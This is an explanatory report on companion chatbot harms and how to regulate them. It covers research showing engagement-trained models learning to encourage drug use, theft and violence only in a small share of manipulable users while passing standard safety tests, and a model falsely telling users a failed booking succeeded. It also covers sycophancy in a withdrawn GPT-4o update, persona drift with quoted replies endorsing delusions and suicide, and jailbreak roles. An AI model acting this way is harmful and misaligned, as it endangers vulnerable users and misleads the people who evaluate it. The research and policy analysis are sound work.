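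Training of this kind maximises the feedback that the model can expect from an average user:

expected feedback = (1 − p) × F(ordinary) + p × F(manipulable)

Here p is the share of users who give good ratings to harmful replies, and each F is the average rating from the corresponding group. In one setting, simulated users described a problem to a "therapist", such as a temptation to go back to drugs. The model had already had safety training and at first gave sensible advice. When every user rewarded encouragement, the model soon began to encourage drug use, theft and violence.

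In a more realistic version, only 2% of the users were manipulable. The model learned to encourage those users and kept giving the other 98% sensible advice. Some invented ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, show why:

| How the model behaves | Ordinary users (98%) | Manipulable users (2%) | Expected feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful with everyone | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.790 |
| Harmful to everyone | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.116 |
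| Harmful only to manipulable users | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.802 |

Harming everyone would greatly lower the score, but harming only the 2% raises it slightly. Training can produce that small gain if the model can tell the 2% from everyone else. The company would see user satisfaction rise from 0.790 to 0.802 and might reasonably take that for a small improvement.

An average safety score would barely change either. If 2% of users were manipulable, and the model gave harmful replies to nine in ten of them and to nobody else, 1.8% of all users would receive one. The model would still score 98.2% on a safety test that used a random sample of users. On an app with 20 million users, that 1.8% would be 360,000 people. A test that included no manipulable users would find none of these replies. After Williams and colleagues trained a model with 2% manipulable users, it scored the same as before on standard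 tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

The researchers also tried to prevent the problem. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, hardly reduced the harmful advice. It did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, which made the model look safer than it was. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. But in a booking task where the booking tool always failed, the model trained on the filtered data stopped falsely telling users it had booked their trip and began talking them out of going.

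The researchers decided what their simulated users would reward, so the experiment cannot show how many real people reward harmful replies. Each "therapy" session was a single exchange, and the manipulable users came with a written description that hinted they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The hint may have made them unusually easy to spot, although the result held without it. A companion app with months of stored conversations would have much more information for identifying such users. The team repeated the main experiment, without the 2% condition, on larger models of up to 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and harmful behaviour rose in those models too.

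### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Something similar happened in April 2025 in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

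The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

Before the release, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It trusted the users' reaction over the testers' and later called that the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's personality block a release even when users' ratings are good. Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI, called any use of thumbs-up data "risky", according to *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*.

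Unlike the simulations, this case involved real users and a large commercial model. It is weaker evidence about cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and the only published account is its own. It does show that a model can become worse for people while their approval of it rises.

The withdrawn update explains few of the harms in the lawsuits, because it was fully live for only about three days. The Raines date the first harmful replies to their son to January 2025, and Alexander Taylor's conversations about conscious AI began in March, both before its release. The rollback removed an extreme case of sycophancy but left much of it in place. OpenAI replaced the update with an earlier version of GPT-4o, the model used in most of the delusional chat logs that Moore and colleagues later collected.

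### Training a model to sound warm

Companion companies want their characters to be warm, and Kirk's trial found that warm models make people more attached. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models, from a small Llama to GPT-4o, to find out what else warmth does. For training data, they had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to sound warmer. GPT-4o was told to write like the user's "closest and most supportive friend" without changing any facts, according to a 2025 version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*.

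The warm models then answered questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Their error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. This was a large increase, since the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. When asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, most models call the claim a hoax, but one warm model began by calling coughing "an interesting response", according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026).

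The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user also mentioned feeling sad. It was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Anger and happiness made no clear difference. A depressed or deluded person is likely to express sadness or false beliefs to a chatbot, so the warm models did worst with the users who most needed accurate answers.

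Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the warm models' errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals in mathematics and refused harmful requests about as often. They wrote shorter replies, but that accounted for little of the difference in errors. The team also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, blunt style, and those models stayed about as accurate as before or improved. Asking a model to be warm in its system prompt also increased errors, though less consistently. Companion apps often create a character this way, with no extra training.

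Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute the explanation in a later study, *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They added a comparison that the first study lacked. They trained models on the same kind of ChatGPT conversations but left the original replies unchanged. These models also got worse, often at least as much as the warm ones. The researchers conclude that the damage comes mainly from training on conversations unlike the test questions.

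The two results may be compatible. Shi's team used about ten times as many conversations as the first study and mostly small models, which lose existing abilities more easily during fine-tuning. The one model in the first study that clearly lost general knowledge was its smallest. With larger models and less data, the cold-trained versions kept their performance, which is hard to explain if the conversations themselves caused the decline.

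Some of Shi and colleagues' own results are also evidence against a warm tone. In a second experiment, they trained models on examples closer to the test questions. One set of examples used a warm tone throughout. The other matched the tone to the task, with direct answers for mathematics, firm ones for users who were wrong and warm ones for emotional support. The table shows the models' scores on a test of whether they stay honest under pressure.

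| Model | Before training | Always warm | Tone matched to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3 8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 55% | 62% |

The test has only 125 questions, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. But constant warmth lowered the score in all three models, and matching the tone gave a better result each time. Fine-tuning seems to cause some of the damage, and indiscriminate warmth seems to add to it, particularly when honesty means contradicting the user.

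### Drift in emotional conversations

Persona drift is a model's gradual move away from its trained, careful character during a conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure it inside three openly available models with 27 to 70 billion parameters.

As a model writes, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which researchers can record. Lu and colleagues had each model play up to 275 characters, such as a consultant or a ghost, and averaged the activations for each one. They also averaged the activations for the model's normal assistant character, then subtracted the average of all the other characters. The result is a direction they call the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along it indicates how close the model is to its normal assistant character.

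They then had three other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models being tested stayed close to their assistant character when they helped with coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in discussions about whether AI is conscious, even though nobody was trying to trick them. The messages that moved them furthest included emotional confessions and demands that they describe their inner experience.

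A model's position depended mostly on the user's latest message, which explained 53% to 77% of the variation, so the word "drift" is misleading if it suggests a slow slide. Practical questions tended to bring the model back. The earlier conversation can also matter, as the *DelusionEval* tests with longer chat histories showed.

The models tended to give more harmful answers when playing characters farther from the assistant character, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. They very rarely gave harmful answers when playing characters close to it. Moving away from the assistant is not always harmful, though. An angel and a demon are about equally far from it, but the models gave more harmful answers as the demon.

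In one example, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was awakening and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen replied, "You're touching the edges of something real". In another, Llama began to claim a special bond with a distressed user, then responded approvingly when the user hinted at suicide.

To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues used a method called activation capping, which sets a minimum position on the axis:

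h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activations, v is the Assistant Axis with its length set to 1, h·v is the current position and τ is the minimum. If the position is 3 and the minimum is 5, the formula adds 2 in the direction of the assistant. If the position is already 7, it changes nothing.

Capping reduced harmful replies to jailbreaks, prompts that deliberately push a model into a harmful role, by nearly 60%. It did not lower scores for mathematics, general knowledge, following instructions or emotional intelligence. For emotional conversations, the team reported only a few examples, in which they replayed the same user messages with capping on. Qwen stopped reinforcing the delusion, and Llama recognised the suicidal thoughts and suggested turning to other people. Capping also requires access to a model's internals, so a company that rents its model from another may be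 unable to use it.

Newer and larger models also drift. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 leading models from ten organisations in long coding sessions and found substantial drift in some of them, even though coding had kept the models in Lu's study stable in short conversations. This fits OpenAI's admission that its safeguards can weaken in long exchanges. Condensing the earlier conversation, as many products do to save space, did not reliably reset the models, but a single message reminding them of their role largely did. Such a reminder would be a simple safeguard if it also works in emotional conversations.

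### The instruction to stay in character

Leaving the assistant character is a fault in an assistant, but users come to roleplay apps for a model that plays other characters. The system prompt's instruction to play one stays in place even if the user mentions suicide.

Assigning a model a role can make it much more likely to give harmful answers. When Lu and colleagues put harmful questions to their three models directly, the models gave harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. With a role attached, the rate was 65% to 89%. These roles, such as an extremist, were jailbreaks written to get harmful answers, so an ordinary companion would give them much less often. But users on some apps can write a character as cruel or reckless as they like, and the model receives that description in the same way as a jailbreak role.

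Models can also follow their instructions less closely as a conversation continues. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Llama 2 drifted significantly from its assigned personality within eight rounds of talking to itself. Lu and colleagues report that the researchers who ran the experiment attributed this to the model paying less attention to its system prompt as the conversation grew. If that also happens in companion apps, a safety rule in the prompt, like the one Nomi adds to its characters, could weaken along with the rest of the character.

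A model can be safe while staying in character. With capping on, Qwen still played a dealer in inside information but refused the illegal requests or suggested legal alternatives. A more direct test for companion apps would be to send one model the same distressed messages with and without a romantic character to play, then vary how strongly the prompt tells it to stay in character.

### Training that keeps the warmth

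Two of the 2026 studies suggest that better training examples can avoid some of the trade-off between warmth and safety. This matters because if a safe model had to be cold, companion companies would have little reason to want one, and many users would object.

Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, started from the idea that ordinary empathetic conversations teach a model to associate warmth with compliance, because the users in them are mostly pleasant. The researchers rewrote the users' messages to be blunt and argumentative, and the replies to be warm and calming. This gave the model many examples of staying kind to someone without giving in.

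They tested this on four small models. The first experiment used existing data. Training one model on a standard set of empathetic conversations raised the success rate of jailbreaks against it from 40% to 75%, while the rate was 36% after training on conversations with disagreeable users. In the second experiment, rewriting only the users' messages made the models safer but no warmer. Rewriting both sides made all four models safer and warmer than they were before training.

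Cheung and Yang measured safety by whether models complied with harmful instructions. They did not test whether the method helps when a sad user holds a false belief, the situation where warmth did the most damage in Ibrahim's study. A model that stays calm with hostile users might still agree with a lonely user's false beliefs.

Shi and colleagues' approach of matching the tone to the task targets sycophancy more directly, but the improvement was small. On a test in which users make their opinions clear, the share of answers in which Llama did not simply agree rose from 3.7% to 9.6%. Llama also got worse at coding. Changing only the system prompt didn't solve the problem either, since GPT-4o-mini gave sycophantic answers 89% of the time even with the best of eight prompts.

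Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies, and rewarding accuracy and warmth together. Neither would help much if the company then rewarded the model for long conversations or thumbs-up ratings, since that would train it to agree with users again.

### Which mechanisms fit the recorded cases

Sycophancy is the explanation best supported by the records. ChatGPT endorsed the London patient's delusions, and the chatbots in the logs of delusional conversations sometimes dismissed evidence against the user's belief. Moore and colleagues found that these chatbots claimed in 3.6% of their messages that other people admired the user. But the transcripts don't show what caused the sycophancy, because training on approval, training for warmth and persona drift would all produce agreeable replies.

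Drift fits the assistant cases particularly well. Taylor and Gavalas both talked at length with an assistant about conscious AI and became emotionally attached to it. Their conversations therefore combined the two kinds that caused the most drift in Lu's models. In Adam Raine's case, ChatGPT allegedly began with encouragement and later helped with a suicide note. Drift could explain that shift, but changes that OpenAI made to the model during those months could explain it equally well.

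The instruction to stay in character most naturally explains why Sarai, Erin and Dany gave replies that suited the story but ignored the danger. Drift explains those replies less well, because the characters were never meant to behave like an assistant.

The evidence linking engagement training to a particular death is weak. Eliza, the character Pierre confided in, ran on a version of GPT-J that Chai had fine-tuned. Around that time, Chai was using a reward model to choose among four drafts of each reply from that same model, selecting for engagement. It is unclear whether the replies Pierre saw were chosen this way. Even if they were, one of the other three drafts might have been just as bad.

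Targeted manipulation is the hardest mechanism to recognise from a lawsuit, which contains only the harmed person's conversations. A model that agreed with everyone would produce the same transcript as one that had learned to target vulnerable users. Investigators could distinguish the two by replaying the conversation with the signs of vulnerability removed. If the advice became sensible, the model was responding to the vulnerability, and the company's training records could then show whether training on users' ratings had caused this.

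## Companion chatbots under the EU AI Act's risk tiers

The EU AI Act classifies a chatbot mainly by the purpose its provider declares, so sycophancy, persona drift and engagement training have little effect on its tier. To classify Character.AI, a regulator would check whether one of the Act's bans applies, then whether the app counts as high-risk, and then whether the company must tell users they are talking to an AI. Although the company is American, Saar points out in *Deathly Chatbots Under the AI Act* that the Act also covers foreign providers if people in the EU use their systems' output.

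### The bans on manipulation and exploitation

Article 5 bans some uses of AI outright, and two of its bans could apply to a companion. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulation, but only if all of these conditions hold:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort someone's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
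- The person takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A character that role-plays grabbing a user's arm to stop them leaving probably meets the first condition. But in De Freitas's experiment, that reply kept people chatting for only about a minute, which falls far short of significant harm. Thongbue Wongbandue's exchange with Meta's "Big sis Billie" would have come closer if it had happened in the EU, because the chatbot told him it was real and he set out to meet it. Even then, Meta could argue that his fatal fall on the way to a train was not a likely result of the deception.

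Companies could also dispute the word "purposefully". In Williams's experiment, a model trained on simulated users' ratings learned to encourage drug use in the 2% of users who approved of it, although nobody had told it to. Under the Act's preamble, a provider need not have intended the harm. This helps regulators, but the preamble only guides how courts interpret the law.

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban again applies only if the system distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm, but the system need not use a manipulative technique. Children clearly qualify, and people with a lasting mental illness probably do. Someone who is lonely, newly bereaved or severely sleep-deprived fits none of the three categories well. An example is "Ms.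 A", the doctors' patient who came to believe she could talk to her dead brother and who had never been psychotic before.

Saar doubts that either ban clearly covers Character.AI, because nobody explicitly designed it to exploit people. But both bans cover a system's effects as well as its objectives, so the lack of a bad motive is not a complete defence. The bigger obstacle is that a regulator would have to prove the chatbot changed what someone did, a question left unresolved when the lawsuits were settled. However, the words "reasonably likely" allow a regulator to act before anyone is hurt, using test results and the company's own logs.

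SciencesPo DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC argue that the "significant harm" condition often leaves out psychological harm. But the preamble mentions psychological health and harm that builds up over time, so the condition could cover emotional dependence. Showing that the harm is significant would still be difficult. In Kirk's trial, for instance, a month with a warm chatbot increased attachment but had no measurable effect on average emotional health.

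Breaking these bans carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The bans have applied since February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them took effect only in August 2026, so regulators and companies have little experience of how they are enforced.

### The routes into the high-risk tier

One way an AI system can qualify as high-risk is by being a medical device that an outside body must assess before the company can sell it. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), a chatbot is likely to be a medical device if its maker markets it as addressing specific mental health conditions or guiding users through therapy. A company that markets much the same chatbot as "wellbeing" support can avoid medical-device classification.

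Character.AI sells entertainment, and its users write most of the "therapist" characters. Under the Act, a product's intended purpose depends partly on the provider's advertising and sales statements, so a company that promoted such characters as treatment could make its product a medical device. A company that only hosted them could reasonably argue that therapy was never its intended purpose. Users may get medical advice in either case. For example, two such characters gave a tester a plan for coming off an antidepressant.

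The other route to high-risk classification is Annex III, which lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. None of them mentions friendship, entertainment or emotional support. The biometrics area does include AI used to recognise emotions, and the European Commission says this could make some companion chatbots high-risk.

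The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. A companion that detects sadness in a trembling voice could therefore be a high-risk emotion recognition system, while one that detects it in a typed message would not be. This gives companies an odd incentive to check only users' words for distress, or not to check at all, because listening for it in their voices would bring high-risk duties.

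The same character, running on the same model, could therefore fall into different tiers:

| How the company offers it | Likely tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| As a text companion, for fun | Disclosure only | No listed use |
| As a voice companion that infers the user's mood from tone | High risk | Emotion recognition |
| As a treatment for depression | High risk, if an outside body must assess it | Medical device |
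| As an interviewer that assesses job applicants | High risk | Employment |

A lonely 14-year-old is probably in more danger from a companion chatbot than a job applicant is from a hiring system. The Act's risk tiers do not reflect this because they depend on the field in which a company offers a system, and nobody has to assess what happens to its users.

General-purpose assistants are usually in the same tier as Character.AI. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which gives regulators some influence over ChatGPT and Gemini. But those duties concern the model, so a small company that builds a companion on someone else's model does not take them on just by writing a persona.

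### What the disclosure duty requires

Most companion chatbots fall only under Article 50. Providers must design a chatbot so that people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. They must give this notice clearly, no later than the start of the first interaction. Article 50 doesn't require them to repeat the notice, check anyone's age, limit how long people chat, or respond in any particular way to a user who mentions suicide.

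Article 50's disclosure requirement would have changed little for Sewell Setzer, because Character.AI already told users that its characters were made up. Saar mentions an allegation that Setzer did not realise he was talking to an AI, and suggests that a notice might have prevented some of his confusion and attachment. But The New York Times reported that he knew the chatbot, Dany, was not a real person and became attached anyway.

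### Does disclosure help people who already know?

In its May 2026 review, the European Commission wrote that the disclosure rules in Article 50 may, "at least to a certain extent", reduce the risks of self-help chatbots, including their psychological impact on users. The evidence on companion chatbots suggests that disclosure has little effect when users already know they are talking to an AI.

A notice that a chatbot is an AI does not contradict a delusion about what the AI can do, as the cases of Pierre and Jonathan Gavalas showed. A notice that the chatbot is not conscious and cannot love anyone would at least address some of these beliefs, but a deluded user may trust the character more than the company.

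Healthier people also respond emotionally to a chatbot they know is artificial. Chatting with one still relieved loneliness in De Freitas's study, and many participants in Kirk's trial chose to spend extra time saying goodbye.

These studies were designed to answer other questions. A better test would give some new users of a companion app a single notice and others repeated or more specific ones, then compare their beliefs, attachment and time spent chatting over several months. It would also have to include people who are already attached, because a notice that works on the first day might have no effect by the hundredth day.

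Disclosure has a better chance of helping people who actually believe a chatbot is human, such as young children and people with cognitive decline. Wongbandue was one of them, and the notice in his chat failed because Billie kept contradicting it. A rule that characters may never claim to be human would have helped him more. A regulator could argue that Article 50 already implies such a rule, since a company has hardly informed users that they are talking to an AI if its chatbot then tells them the opposite.

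### The Commission's review of May 2026

Every year the European Commission has to consider whether to change the Act's list of bans or the uses in Annex III. It published its first review on 20 May 2026. Companions came up repeatedly, but the Commission did not propose adding them to either list. It said the existing bans might already cover the most harmful ones, pointed to the emotion-recognition and disclosure rules, and promised to monitor companions and mental health chatbots closely "in the coming years". It identified only one potential gap in the bans, which was for AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

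The Commission's evidence included the views of EU governments and a public consultation. Most governments thought it was too early to change anything, although one asked whether therapy chatbots that are not medical devices should be high-risk. The consultation, held in the summer of 2025, drew 547 responses, and about 20% of respondents wanted changes to the uses or areas in Annex III. This figure is a poor measure of satisfaction with the list because the Commission counted everyone who skipped the question as content with it. Companies and business or other associations also sent far more responses than civil society groups did.

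The Commission reviewed 3,791 incidents in an OECD database that gathers reports automatically, mainly from the news. It set aside almost half as outside the Act or covered by other laws, and more for other reasons. It examined about 30% (roughly 1,140) more closely. About two thirds of these were relevant to the bans, and the other third (about 380) seemed to fall within one of Annex III's eight areas.

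The Commission compared an incident with the high-risk list in Annex III only if it fell within an area already on the list, so this method was unlikely to show that the list omitted companion chatbots. A teenager's death after months of roleplay with a chatbot falls within none of the eight areas, so it could count as a possible breach of the Act's bans but not as a reason to extend Annex III.

The Commission also covered only incidents reported from 1 January 2024 to 31 May 2025. That period includes Megan Garcia's lawsuit over Setzer's death, but not the 2023 reports of Pierre's death, the best-known case in the EU. The Raines sued OpenAI in August 2025 and the Peraltas sued Character.AI a month later, both after the period ended. Most of the psychiatric case reports, the large trials and OpenAI's estimates of users in distress also came later. The Commission's incident evidence was almost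 a year old when it published its review.

The European Commission acknowledged several of these limits, including the incomplete database and the lack of experience with the Act. Its decision to wait was defensible given the evidence it had collected, but that evidence does little to show whether companion chatbots are safe. The next annual review is due in 2026, and the Commission would have much more evidence to consider if that review covered a longer period of incidents.

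The Commission could not move most companions into the high-risk tier by itself, even with better evidence. Under Article 7, it can add a use to Annex III without new legislation only if the use falls within one of the eight existing areas and poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed. It might be able to add companions that analyse voices, since biometrics is one of the areas. For ordinary text companions, Parliament and the member governments would have to amend the Act to add or widen an area. The Commission does not have to review the areas themselves until 2 August 2028.

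### How companions measure up against the Act's criteria

If the areas listed in Annex III did not rule out companion chatbots, the Commission would compare them with the uses already listed there. It would consider how severe and how likely the harm could be, how widely people use the product, and several other criteria.

Severity is the easiest to judge. The alleged harms include death, psychosis and the sexual exploitation of children, and few uses listed in Annex III can lead to anything worse. The Act also bars the Commission from treating harm to health as easily reversible.

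Use is also extensive, especially among children. Galissaire (2026), in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, describes a survey of 970 French children aged 11 to 17, in which 16% of the 11- and 12-year-olds said they regularly used AI companions. In the Australian survey, only 8% of children aged 10 to 17 had ever tried one, so some of the French children may have understood the term more loosely. Among the French users of companions, 59% said they spent more time on them than they would like, compared with 45% of users of general-purpose AI. These answers are subjective, as Galissaire stresses, and are not evidence of addiction.

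The probability of serious harm is much harder to assess, because no study reported so far has measured how often companions cause it and the trials were too small to detect rare events. However, the Act doesn't require a precise estimate. Article 7 allows the Commission to consider "documented allegations" as well as proven harm, so it could give weight to lawsuits that settled before a verdict.

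Even with reliable rates, companion chatbots would be hard to compare with the listed uses, because many of those uses threaten people's rights more than their lives. Suppose a hiring tool unfairly rejects 10,000 of the million people it screens, while a companion chatbot contributes to 10 deaths among a million users. The Act has no formula for deciding which risk is greater, so the Commission would have to make a judgement.

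Some of the remaining criteria support classifying companions as high-risk, and others weigh against it. Many users are young or otherwise vulnerable, and they share very sensitive information. But they can stop using a companion, whereas a job applicant usually cannot avoid the employer's software. The Commission must also consider benefits, such as short-term relief from loneliness, and whether other laws already reduce the risk.

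There seems to be a good case for placing companion chatbots open to children in the high-risk tier, based on severity, use and vulnerability, even though the probability of harm is unknown. The case is weaker for adult-only chatbots, because adults are better able to judge the product and have a stronger claim to choose it for themselves.

### The dispute over reclassification

Saar wants Annex III to include systems designed to interact with people and significantly influence their judgement or emotions. Bans suit conduct that is plainly wrong from the start, but a companion's effects may develop over months and differ between users. Providers of high-risk systems must look for such risks before selling the product and continue to monitor them afterwards. SciencesPo DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC similarly recommend stricter duties for more immersive companions, and want the Act to recognise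 dependence and emotional manipulation as harms even without physical injury.

High-risk status would also produce some of the missing evidence. Providers of high-risk systems must keep logs and report serious incidents to the authorities, including deaths and serious harm to health that their systems indirectly caused. The Commission says it needs more evidence before it considers changing Annex III, but companion companies have no such duty until the annex is changed. Until then, the Commission will depend heavily on journalists, researchers and American lawsuits for evidence.

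The Commission's main argument for waiting is that the law already bans the worst conduct and that other EU laws cover much of the rest. The bans are a deterrent, but a regulator has to prove that all their conditions are met, usually after the product is on sale. The other laws have gaps too. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to protect minors, but it exempts micro and small companies, according to Galissaire's *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* (2026). Glimpse.AI, the seven-person company that makes Nomi, would probably be exempt. It is also doubtful that an app for private conversations with one character counts as a platform. Data protection law has had more effect, as Italy's action against Replika showed, but it mainly governs how companies use personal information.

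EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to bring in stricter rules on compensation for harm from defective products. The revised product liability law covers software and medically recognised psychological harm. The law could make companies more careful, but each claimant will still need evidence that a defect in the chatbot caused the harm.

Critics of heavy regulation also worry about what users would lose. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argues for transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms, and warns that blanket bans and age verification could cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose is writing about American bills, and high-risk status under the EU Act is not a ban. But the paperwork could drive small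 companies out of the market or out of Europe, and some users would miss their chatbots.

A more practical objection is that the high-risk duties fit companions poorly. They are designed for systems run by an organisation, such as an employer or a bank, that can assign someone to supervise them. Millions of people talk to companions privately at home. Human oversight could be limited to chats that a filter flags, but even that would intrude on very personal conversations and require a lot of staff.

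Reclassification could also miss most companion-type use. Most of the Australian children who had used AI this way had never opened a companion app. If Annex III listed only products that companies intend as companions, it would leave out ChatGPT, which features in many of the most serious allegations. Listing every chatbot that users can bond with would cover almost all chatbots, including assistants used mostly for homework and email. Saar's wording, "designed to" influence emotions, would lead companies to dispute whether they had designed their products to do that.

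The case for reclassifying companion chatbots as high-risk is strongest for three of the high-risk duties: assessing risks before release, keeping records and reporting serious incidents. Lawmakers could require these of any chatbot that allows long personal conversations with children, without applying the whole set of duties written for banks and employers.

### Delays and new proposals

The high-risk rules were still unsettled when the Commission published its review. They were due to apply to Annex III uses from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act. Under that proposal, the rules would apply six months after the Commission confirmed that technical standards and other support were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027. In May 2026 the Commission reported that Parliament and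 EU governments were still negotiating, and that it was still drafting its guidelines on which systems are high-risk.

More than 80 children's rights, family and mental health organisations and experts had objected to the Omnibus in a joint letter in February, saying that it challenged key protections in the Act, including those on high-risk systems and transparency (Eurochild, 2026). The high-risk rules never applied to most companions, so delaying the rules affects only the exceptions, such as a companion that infers emotions from a user's voice. Guidelines could clarify such cases, but they cannot add to the eight high-risk areas in Annex III.

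Some critics have looked to consumer law instead. Goutbeek (2026), writing for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, argues that existing EU regulation of companions is insufficient and makes three proposals for the Digital Fairness Act. The Commission published its proposal for that law on 11 November 2026. The law would ban any trader from designing or running an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover in cross-border cases that it handles itself.

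This ban would avoid two of the difficulties with Article 5 of the AI Act, because it has no "significant harm" condition and applies regardless of the product's purpose. The proposal also describes vulnerability more broadly, including any misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair a consumer's judgement. That could cover a bereaved user whom the AI Act's three categories leave out. A reply such as "Please don't leave me" might well count as manipulation, but lawyers would first have to settle whether a character's words are part of the interface.

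The proposal would also let users switch off addictive features such as endless scrolling, according to *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (The Brussels Times, 2026). It is less clear what users would switch off in a companion chatbot, where the addictive feature may be the affection its character expresses. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) lists AI agents among the areas where the proposal's level of protection still needs careful study.

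The KIDS Act, which the Commission published on 17 September 2026, is the proposal that deals most directly with companions. In November 2025, Parliament had voted 483 to 82 for a resolution on protecting minors online (European Parliament, *Protection of minors online*, 2025). The draft resolution had called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions unless parents agreed (European Parliament, *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*). The Commission's proposal would instead let children under 13 use companions if a parent enabled and controlled their access, although they generally could not hold social media accounts (Galissaire).

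*Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) describes the proposal's main duties. Providers of companions and general chatbots that minors can use would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They would have to assess risks before release, and could not by default reuse what a child had said in earlier conversations, except where safety required it. The authorities that enforce the AI Act would supervise them. The proposal would thus subject companion providers to some duties similar to those for high-risk systems without changing Annex III, and would also cover the assistants that most children use.

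It does so only for minors, however, and Parliament and the governments still have to agree on it. Roeingh also doubts that companies can tell in advance when attachment will become dependence, and notes that the article on chatbots does not expressly cover how companies train their models. A company could stop a character from remembering a child's earlier conversations but still reward the model in training for keeping children talking.

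## Rules that classify chatbots by function or by user

The EU's proposed KIDS Act would set requirements for chatbots that children can use, whatever purpose the company declares. American states, China and Australia already have similar rules. Some apply to any chatbot that can keep up a relationship, and others depend on the user's age or signs of distress.

### California's SB 243

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the state's first companion law, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", for example by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. The definition depends on what the chatbot can do, so a company can't avoid the law by selling its product as entertainment. ChatGPT probably qualifies too, because the law exempts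 customer service and productivity bots only if people use them for nothing else.

The law exempts a video game character if it can reply only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a conversation about anything else unrelated to the game. For example, an innkeeper who sells potions and gives directions is exempt unless the character can also talk about the divorce of a player's parents.

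Companies that offer companion chatbots must:

- tell users that the chatbot is artificial, if a reasonable person might take it for a human
- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service
- warn that companions may not suit some minors
- tell users they know to be minors that they are talking to an AI, and remind them at least every three hours to take a break
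- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot showing those minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The duties towards minors apply only if the company knows the user's age, so a 13-year-old who enters a false birth date gets the adult version.

From July 2027, companies must also send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report that describes their protocols and gives the number of crisis referrals they issued. That number will be hard to interpret. For example, an app that detects 90% of its 1,000 users in crisis would report 900 referrals, while one that detects 20% of its 4,000 would report 800. The second app would look slightly safer even though it missed 3,200 people.

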